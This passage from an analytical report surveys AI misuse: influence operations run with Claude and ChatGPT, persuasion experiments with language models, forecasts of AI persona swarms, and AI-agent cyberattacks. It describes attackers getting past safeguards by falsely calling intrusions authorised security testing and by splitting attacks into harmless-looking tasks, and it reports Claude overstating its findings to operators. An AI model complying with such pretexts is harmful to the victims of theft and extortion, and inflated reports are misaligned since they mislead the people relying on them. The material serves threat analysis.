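Several of these operators were selling a service. Anthropic reported that LKM's network took whichever political side its current client was paying for, but couldn't confirm who the clients were. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political posts and for retail brands. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The Rybar user had ChatGPT translate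 and edit sales pitches for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which was budgeted at up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the pitches.

Hiring a firm lets a politician or government deny involvement and run an operation they might not have the skills to build. A firm that already has templates and software can also take on a new client with little extra work. The Kenyan operator, for example, only had to change the topic and hashtag.

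Influence operations have to report results to whoever is paying, and AI now writes many of these reports. The reports are a poor guide to what happened. The Malaysian platform had a dashboard that counted the likes and views its own fake accounts had generated, and its users could set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic couldn't verify the dashboard's totals, but even if they were accurate, a client could have learned very little from them about how many Malaysians had seen the content.

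Operators are sometimes more candid about their reach in internal reports. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It rates an influence operation by how far its content has spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Both providers now use it, and the table shows how they rated some of their cases.

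| Category | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform | Kenyan political posts; Chinese campaign about US data centres |
| Two | The content is on several platforms, with no sign of spread beyond the operation's own activity | LKM's 70 news sites; the Malaysian platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms share or see the content | Bangladeshi fake news; the Burke Institute; Rybar |
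| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic; Iranian operation with fake journalists |
| Five | A prominent figure repeats the content or responds to it | Russian front research centre in Latin America |
| Six | The operation leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these cases |

The Kenyan operation was astroturfing, which means making a centrally run campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. Its operator asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets. Anthropic found that the tweets stayed among fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, which puts the operation in Category One.

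A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI placed the Rybar operation only at the top of Category Three, despite its 1.4 million subscribers and a tweet with 150,000 views, because it didn't see mainstream news outlets pick up the content. It placed another Russian operation, whose Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, at the low end of Category Four because African news sites published its articles. Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. The university's library had no record of him, and his photograph matched one on a St Petersburg law student's profile.

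The boundaries between the lower categories are blurry too. LKM's network published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and got a Two. The Bangladeshi operation got a Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, although Anthropic found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. OpenAI described Category Three as including some signs of a breakout to authentic audiences. By that standard the Bangladeshi case might well be a Two, so the ratings are better read as rough descriptions than as measurements.

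### Why a radio station reached further than 70 websites

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts, briefings and posts that looked like the work of local journalists. Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the country, broadcast the content daily. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation by the project All Eyes on Wagner. Telegram channels also amplified the content, and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because of this spread.

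The operator also used Claude to manage staff, having it draft a scoring system for deciding whom to keep and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". To provoke action by the security forces, the operator asked Claude to name real individuals as militants. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead.

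Unlike a new website, a station like this already has listeners, who tune in out of habit and don't need to search for anything or follow an account. They may trust it as a local voice, and other outlets have reason to repeat what it broadcasts. It is also hard to remove, because social media platforms, which can quickly delete hundreds of fake accounts, have no power over an FM transmitter. Across its nine cases, Anthropic saw the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content, including by FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television.

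State backing doesn't guarantee a big audience for any particular item, though. One Claude-written post on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel had about 2,000 views. Anthropic gives no listening figures for Radio Lengo Songo, so the Category Four rating is based on the kind of outlet rather than a count of listeners. The station had existed for years before anyone there could have used Claude, and the rating describes the reach of the whole operation, most of which Wagner had already paid for by then.

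### False fronts and real newspapers

Operators without their own broadcaster can try to get into someone else's outlet. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described two operations that did this, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI rated them 5 and 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, writes that the center recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. These employees wrote much of its published material. The wider campaign aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but some of it also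 appeared designed to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

The events behind the top rating began in Peru. The operators said they had posed as a regional education authority and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI called the operation the widest-reaching influence operation it had come across.

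AI wrote rather little of the operation's material. The operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors, and less often to create fake material. Some reports claimed credit for events the operators had not caused. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) raises the possibility that the operators belonged to the influence network once run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's late leader. That would connect them to the radio station in Bangui, but the link is unproven.

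AI mattered more to the Iranian operation, which appeared to be working for hire. Its operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles, and published almost 100. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University who co-wrote the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a few years ago a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to write text that legitimate outlets would publish. If he is right, fluent writing can help an operator reach an existing audience. But one of the fake authors also posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

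### Harm that needs no audience

Some operations do serious harm without persuading the public of anything. The Chinese user who asked about Takaichi also wrote reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against government critics, with over 100 listed tactics. According to these reports, operators made a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. They also claimed to have provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and filed thousands of complaints about his replies. Operators supposedly once posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States.

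OpenAI couldn't confirm all of this, but an outside news report from 2023 described the false death notices, and X had restricted Hui's account by November 2025. Such tactics may be meant to reach only one frightened person or one moderator, so a scale that measures public spread will underrate them. The user wrote in the reports that some dissidents had become less active or given up entirely.

### How far to trust the providers' accounts

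Nearly all of these cases come from companies describing misuse of their own products. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The share that reached Category Three or Four is therefore weak evidence about influence operations in general. The sample could be skewed in either direction, because providers may leave out dull failures but also catch careless operators more easily. The Iranian propagandists, for example, hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude where they worked.

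Each provider also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic says it loses visibility once an operation goes live and then relies on public evidence and other companies. Operators also move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator after a tip from OpenAI about repeated misuse of OpenAI's platform. The Chinese reports mention open-weight models running on local machines, which no provider can monitor.

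Finally, the providers have an interest in how they present these operations. Anthropic writes that it disrupted LKM's network early, before the network could build an authentic audience. But the firm registered its domains in mid-2025 and was publishing coordinated articles by 11 September, while the report covers disruptions from December onwards. The network had at least two and a half months and thousands of articles to find readers, so a simpler explanation for its lack of an authentic audience is that few people wanted to read it. The same report lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session" among its trends, but the underlying case study, about an operation that Anthropic tied to officials of the United Arab Emirates, doesn't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience.

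OpenAI had a more direct stake in the Chinese campaign about data centres, because it needs more of them and benefits if people associate opposition to them with foreign propaganda. The operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. OpenAI presented the campaign as an attack on a foundation of American technological leadership, but it also called the debate over energy prices legitimate and rated the campaign Category One. OpenAI's report covers a separate Chinese campaign too, about technology and tariffs, linked to accounts that targeted OpenAI itself by falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

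Outsiders can check some of this. Wack and colleagues downloaded DC Weekly's archive, and the Council on Foreign Relations could ask its own experts about the Burke Institute. Anthropic published a sample of LKM's domains and the X accounts paired with them, so other researchers can examine what the network posted. They can't see the prompts or the account records, so they have to rely on Anthropic's description of them.

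## Whether AI persuasion and faked agreement change opinions

Most of the influence operations that providers have described reached few real people, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the public reads such material. An operator with an audience can try to change opinions by giving people arguments, or through false independence, which misleads them about what everybody else thinks.

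Researchers have tested the first route on tens of thousands of people. For the second there is mostly theory, some arithmetic and a simulation.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with adults in the UK about 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to push them towards one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the study measured persuasion as the gap between the two groups' final ratings.

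Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants for three studies through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The abstract's total of 76,977 would count anyone who joined more than one study more than once, so the number of different people may be smaller.

In the average condition, a chat shifted people's opinions by 9.4 points. To find out what would raise that number, the researchers varied the models, the instructions and the post-training, which is any training or adaptation after a model has learned from its main body of text. The most effective kind of post-training used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each of a dozen or more candidate replies would change the person's mind, so that the system can send the one predicted to persuade most.

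| Change | Extra shift (points) | Shift without it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Adding a reward model to open-weight models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The abstract reports gains in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training and 27% from prompting (the instructions given to the model). The 51% is a best case, and on average the reward model made the open-weight models about 32% more persuasive and the commercial ones only about 6%.

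The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, an open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the GPT-4o that OpenAI offered in August 2024. A threat actor can run a model of that size without any provider monitoring its use. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations for which the researchers knew how much each person's opinion had moved. An influence operation would struggle to collect data like that, because strangers on social media don't rate their opinions before and after reading a post.

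Model size and personalisation mattered less than many people had feared. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers personalised arguments by giving models each person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some conditions their age, gender and politics. None of these personalisation methods added more than a point.

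Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for customised messages. They found none for interactive messages either, whereas the *Science* study found one. There, a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 10.5. The *Science* study was larger, so it was better able to detect a difference of that size. Even so, the 200-word message had about two-thirds of the conversation's effect, at least when people were paid to read it.

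### Facts, including wrong ones

AI models were more persuasive when told to rely on facts and evidence than when told to use storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values or several other persuasion techniques. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims per conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

They then used an AI model to check 466,769 of these claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share was lower where the models were most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

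The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among those initially opposed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

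Across the whole study, inaccurate claims didn't seem to persuade better than accurate ones. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more factual claims eventually runs out of true ones. If he is right, a propagandist who only wants to win arguments will spread a good deal of false information even without asking the model for it.

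### Voters, petitions and debating champions

Findings about political issues in a survey may not apply to candidates people have been hearing about for years. Lin and colleagues studied real elections in an experiment that *Nature* published at the same time as the *Science* study. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with it, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

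The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Waldron reports that the larger shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in the two previous elections. Someone who goes from 10 to 14 on the scale would still vote for Trump, so the result doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved about 10 points. Perhaps Americans had firmer opinions of two very familiar candidates.

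Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained a month later, so a shift of 3.9 points would have shrunk to about 1.3. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month.

A change of opinion may not lead to action, though. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A chat with a persuasive model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won most signatures, and the "facts and evidence" strategy came last of eight for signatures. Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed mainly among those who didn't. An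 operator who wants a crowd at a protest may therefore gain more by talking to sympathisers than by trying to change minds.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points in text chats, and AI models under the same conditions moved them 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters against the AI didn't close the gap. But the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human typing speed and cut its replies from an average of almost 300 words to about 51. Comments on social media tend to be short, so an AI-run fake account in a comment thread may have no such advantage over a skilled human, although it can work in many more threads.

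### People who aren't paid to listen

All of these experiments paid participants and provided a persuasive model. Somebody scrolling through a phone can ignore a post, read half of it or go straight to a reply that contradicts it. The effect in ordinary life depends on how many people see a message, how many of them pay attention, how much it changes their opinions and how long the change lasts. In a survey experiment, nearly all participants see the message and pay attention to it.

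Suppose experiments correctly find that a chatbot moves everyone who finishes a conversation by 10 points, and that a third of that shift lasts a month. If only one in 100 of the people an operator targets would finish the conversation without being paid, the average shift in the target group after a month would be about 0.03 points, and the campaign would have failed.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in the field. They built a chatbot with web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters from three US states to use it in place of their usual one. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject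 could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same topic at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the five-point survey scale, the shifts were 0.05 and 0.49 points. The researchers also treated one survey item as a ballot proposal. Hidden persuasion changed the vote by one percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

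The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it. Exposure had been even lower until the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. But rarity can't fully explain the small effect. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it because of the experiment was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

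A passing mention is also a weak form of argument. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some of the difference in effect may be due to fading, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. People who'd had a natural opening for the topic within a day of the final survey showed a larger effect, about 0.10, but their own behaviour determined who was in that group, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment.

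Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Both choices should have made persuasion easier than in an election campaign. But the chatbot was told to be subtle and was not trained specifically to persuade, so a company that pushed harder could probably change opinions more, though it would risk losing customers. Even the subtle chatbot's users were slightly more likely than the control group to say it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

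The threat actor in this scenario is a company that controls a popular chatbot. Someone with a few hundred fake accounts gets much less attention, but has no customers to lose and can choose whom to approach. The operators who impersonated an Iranian activist had both conditions that made the paid experiments work, because the activist's contacts were willing to talk and the conversations were about politics.

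### The AI swarm argument

The second route, faked agreement, doesn't depend on good arguments. An AI swarm is a set of many AI-run personas that coordinate towards one goal while appearing independent. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues predict that such swarms will be able to fake agreement. The forecast, by 22 researchers, lists five capabilities that would distinguish a swarm from older networks of bots.

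The first capability is coordination without a central commander. One operator could set a goal for thousands of personas, which would then share information and adjust their messages among themselves. The second is infiltration, in which the personas work out who talks to whom, join a community and adopt its concerns. Third, they would be hard to detect, because each could have its own vocabulary and posting hours, whereas current detection methods mostly look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. Fourth, they could constantly test versions of a message against each other and keep whichever gets more response. Fifth, a persona can stay in a community for years without tiring.

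The swarm can then create a false consensus in a few steps. It introduces the same claim into many communities at about the same time, and in each one the claim seems to come from several locals who don't know one another. Members conclude that most people like them already believe it, and some adopt it or stop arguing against it. Real users then repeat the claim to their own contacts, so the faked agreement becomes partly genuine. Schroeder and colleagues also describe other harms, including mass harassment and contamination of the text used to train future models.

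The paper's argument is weakest where it assumes that people who see agreement will come to share it. It states this very strongly: "Citizens update opinions based on perceived peer norms, not evidence." That is hard to reconcile with the chatbot experiments, in which evidence moved people most. Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who co-wrote the paper, were also senior authors on the *Science* study that found this. People presumably respond to both peer norms and evidence, but Schroeder and colleagues don't estimate how much a faked majority would change anyone's opinion.

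### Faking a majority

Agreement is easy to fake in the right conditions. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 users of a local forum (40%) support a plan to close a road to cars. If an operator adds 300 fake users who all support it, 700 of the 1,300 apparent users (54%) are now in favor. Nobody has changed their mind, but a newcomer who counts the supporters will think the plan has a majority.

In general, if *s* of *n* real users support a view and *f* fake supporters join, apparent support is

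(*s* + *f*) / (*n* + *f*)

and it passes one half once *f* is greater than *n* − 2*s*. With 400 real supporters, the operator needs just over 200 fakes. With 100 real supporters, the number is over 800. Faking a majority is therefore much easier on a question that already divides people than for a view hardly anybody holds.

In the example, all 1,000 users make their opinions known, but on most forums the majority only read. If 100 people comment, and they split the same way as the full group, 21 fake commenters are enough to tip the apparent balance. This version is probably more realistic, and it doesn't need advanced AI, since a patient person could run 21 accounts by hand. A swarm could do the same in thousands of forums at once and keep the accounts convincing.

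### How many voices are independent

Schroeder and colleagues also worry about the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's average guess to be better than most of its members' guesses. Averaging works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, so it doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake.

Statisticians can put a number on this. If *n* people each make an estimate, and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of

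*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent estimates. When *r* is 0, this equals *n*. When *r* is 1, it equals 1, because everyone is repeating the same estimate. With 1,000 voices and a correlation of only 0.05, the result is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. Adding more voices hardly helps. At the same correlation, 10,000 voices are also worth about 20, and no number of voices can be worth more than 1/*r*.

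The 300 fake users on the forum would be enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. Suppose the forum is estimating how much traffic the closed road would push into nearby streets. The 1,000 real users all judge independently, and the 300 fakes all repeat a single estimate. About 5% of all possible pairs among the 1,300 accounts are then pairs of fakes, which are perfectly correlated. Even at this small overall correlation, the formula gives only about 19 independent voices, compared with 1,000 before the fakes joined.

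Real crowds are never that independent, because people read the same newspapers and listen to the same friends. If the 1,000 real users already had a correlation of 0.05, they would be worth about 20 independent voices before the operator arrived and about 12 afterwards, a real loss but a much smaller one than for an independent crowd. However, the formula understates the swarm's damage because it assumes that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. An operator pushes every fake estimate in the same direction, and averaging can't remove that bias. The formula also applies only to questions with a right answer, such as how much traffic would move, and not to whether the forum should want the road closed.

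### Simulated swarms and real ones

Some of the capabilities needed to fake agreement already exist. Hundreds of agents coordinated in the attack on Hugging Face, although they weren't trying to influence anyone's opinions.

The influence operations that providers have reported look more like an earlier stage. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) defines a swarm as agents that keep partly stable identities, share information, adapt to feedback and pursue their goal with some autonomy. If humans still direct most of what the accounts do, the accounts are only "coordinated synthetic personas". The Malaysian platform seems to fit that category, and none of the cases described earlier clearly meets the definition of a swarm.

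In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated a whole campaign on a social network with 10,000 simulated civilians. Three of the seven authors also worked on the swarm paper. The team ran the simulation with and without 1,000 AI operators, 13 times each. In one set of runs, the operators tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects. In another, they tried to reduce trust in public institutions. About half of the civilians interacted with an operator's account. All three opinions moved in the intended direction, by 0.13, 0.13 and 0.34 on the simulator's own scale.

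These figures "do not estimate real-world persuasion", as Olejnik and colleagues state. A language model wrote the operators' posts and also judged how the posts would affect the civilians, and a fixed rule then converted its judgements into changes of opinion. If the rule makes civilians too easy to persuade, the results will overstate the campaign's effect. The simulation also isn't a full test of the swarm forecast, because a hidden manager guided the operators, which made the coordination partly central. It does show that current software can run a campaign with 1,000 coordinated operators from planning to evaluation, and the researchers also ran a version with 10,000 operators and 100,000 civilians.

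### Russia's Twitter campaign of 2016

The best-known real campaign of this kind gives little support to the forecast. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could have missed a small effect but would probably have detected a large one.

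They reply that human labour held the campaign back. Its staff had to write every post, produced crude messages, and were slow to learn what worked. Language models remove these limits, so on this view the failure in 2016 is weak evidence about what a swarm could do.

The reply is right about production but less convincing about attention, which seems to have been the tighter limit. If the agency had posted ten times as much and the same 1% of users had still seen 70% of it, most of the additional posts would have gone to people who were already seeing plenty. The Rybar tweets support this, since their reach seems to have depended mainly on which account posted them. Swarms that infiltrate communities and stay for years might overcome this limit, and that part of the forecast would matter most if it came true.

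Researchers would still need to test whether people who see the fake crowd change their minds. They could randomly vary how many apparent supporters of a policy people see in an ordinary feed, then ask those people for their opinions several weeks later. Velez and colleagues ran a similar test of a chatbot's arguments. Neither the swarm paper nor *IO Factory* includes such a test for crowds.

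## Coordinated cyberattacks run with AI agents

Extra labour from AI agents can cause harm more directly in a cyberattack than in an influence operation, which fails if nobody pays attention to it. In August 2025, the most striking reported case was a criminal who used an AI coding tool to help extort organisations. By November 2026, it was an attack that Google's analysts believe ran without a human at any stage.

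### People, agents and shared suppliers

In a coordinated attack, many actions, or actions against many targets, serve one goal. People can coordinate an attack by dividing the work. For example, the group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 seems to have broken into networks and then passed its access to other teams.

In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, Chinese-speaking operators ran "agent swarms", in which a lead agent split a job among many other agents working in parallel. The operators, at least two of whom were undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. According to Anthropic, some of their agents kept collecting information and looking for software flaws while the operators were away.

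Sometimes the victims are linked because they all keep data with the same supplier. A ShinyHunters affiliate took data from roughly 200 organisations by breaking into a software company they all used.

A defence against one kind of coordination may not work against another. A provider can ban the accounts that run a group of agents, but a ban might not have protected the 200 customers, who depended on their supplier's security, which neither they nor the provider controlled.

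### One criminal and 17 organisations

In March 2025, criminals were still using chatbots only for advice and building malicious software and scam emails themselves by copying and pasting from the conversations, as Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, recalled in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

A few months later, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out the intrusions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published that August, describes a data theft campaign that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files instead of locking them as ransomware does. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

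Claude searched thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped during live break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that quoted their financial figures. The criminal had given it standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing.

It is less clear how much the criminal decided. In August, Anthropic wrote that Claude had made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. In November, when reporting a newer case, it described the humans in the earlier one as "very much in the loop directing operations". Both descriptions could be true if the criminal set the goals and Claude chose how to achieve them, but the second makes the newer case look like a bigger advance.

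### GTG-1002

The newer case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and got into a handful of them.

The operators chose a target and entered it into a system they had built around Claude Code. The system had Claude map the target's network, look for weaknesses, exploit them, collect passwords and sort the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It broke the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests.

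Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People decided whether to move from scouting targets to attacking them, whether to use stolen passwords to get further into a target's systems, and which data to take. Anthropic said in its announcement that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

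Those reviews were necessary because Claude often overstated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. An operator who trusted every report would have wasted a lot of time.

### What critics made of it

Anthropic originally announced that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". No human hacker could keep up with even two requests per second, but that rate is about a thousandth of the speed first claimed.

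Klein qualified the claim of autonomy. He told CyberScoop that building the system was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, which a figure for tactical work doesn't include. He estimated that without it, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people. He also said that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic treated this schedule as evidence of who the attackers were. It also suggests that the agents had limited autonomy, because agents that could run the campaign unattended would not have needed to stop in the evening.

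Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could already detect them. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately with firms and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but noted that outsiders still couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up.

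Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose provider was likely to catch them, and suggested they might have wanted publicity. A commentary in SC Media pointed out that Anthropic hadn't explained how it identified the group and that no government had publicly confirmed the attribution. It also put the success rate at roughly 10% to 17%, which could mean that the targets' defences worked or that the method had serious limits.

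The criticism about evidence was fair, and Anthropic's September 2026 report does publish indicators for several groups. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques is a weaker objection, because Anthropic's main claim was that one operator could now do the work of a team, and ordinary tools are enough for that. The success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort each attempt took. Three to five break-ins may be an excellent result for an intelligence service if the other 25 attempts took little work.

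### The cases of 2026

A Russian espionage group's use of AI shows how the technology can weaken a standard defence. The group's methods and targets matched those of Midnight Blizzard, which earlier public reporting links to the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

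When a security company learns to recognise a piece of malicious software, the attackers normally have to spend time and money replacing it. This group had AI agents test its software against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, but concedes that attackers can stay ahead of detection this way "at least in theory". Anthropic doesn't measure how long the rebuilt versions went undetected.

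The group also targeted shared suppliers. It broke into at least three companies that run guest wifi for hotels so that it could reach travellers, particularly people connected with Ukraine.

The ShinyHunters affiliates were less selective and much faster. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. In another attack, an affiliate used one stolen developer key to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The affiliate who robbed the 200 organisations also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let a thief enter an account without its password. A breach at a different supplier exposed data from thousands of customer organisations.

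In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets, including a campaign management platform. AI agents took about 140,000 records from that platform, including data on people's political opinions. The operation ran for a month using only access keys stolen from other AI customers, who were presumably charged for the usage.

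The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with tens of millions of rows from older leaks, including health identifiers and justice system records. Working alone with an AI model, they built a set of anonymous websites where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name. Many of the records had already leaked, but separately and with no link to a person's politics, so joining them put those people in new danger.

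The hacktivist broke into a third of their targets, while GTG-1002 broke into at most about a sixth of its targets. This doesn't mean the hacktivist was more skilled, because political parties and small media outlets are probably easier to break into than large technology companies.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

As with influence operations, the published cases give little information about what most attackers do with AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's actions to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

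Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malicious software, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, going from one computer to others inside a network after breaking in.

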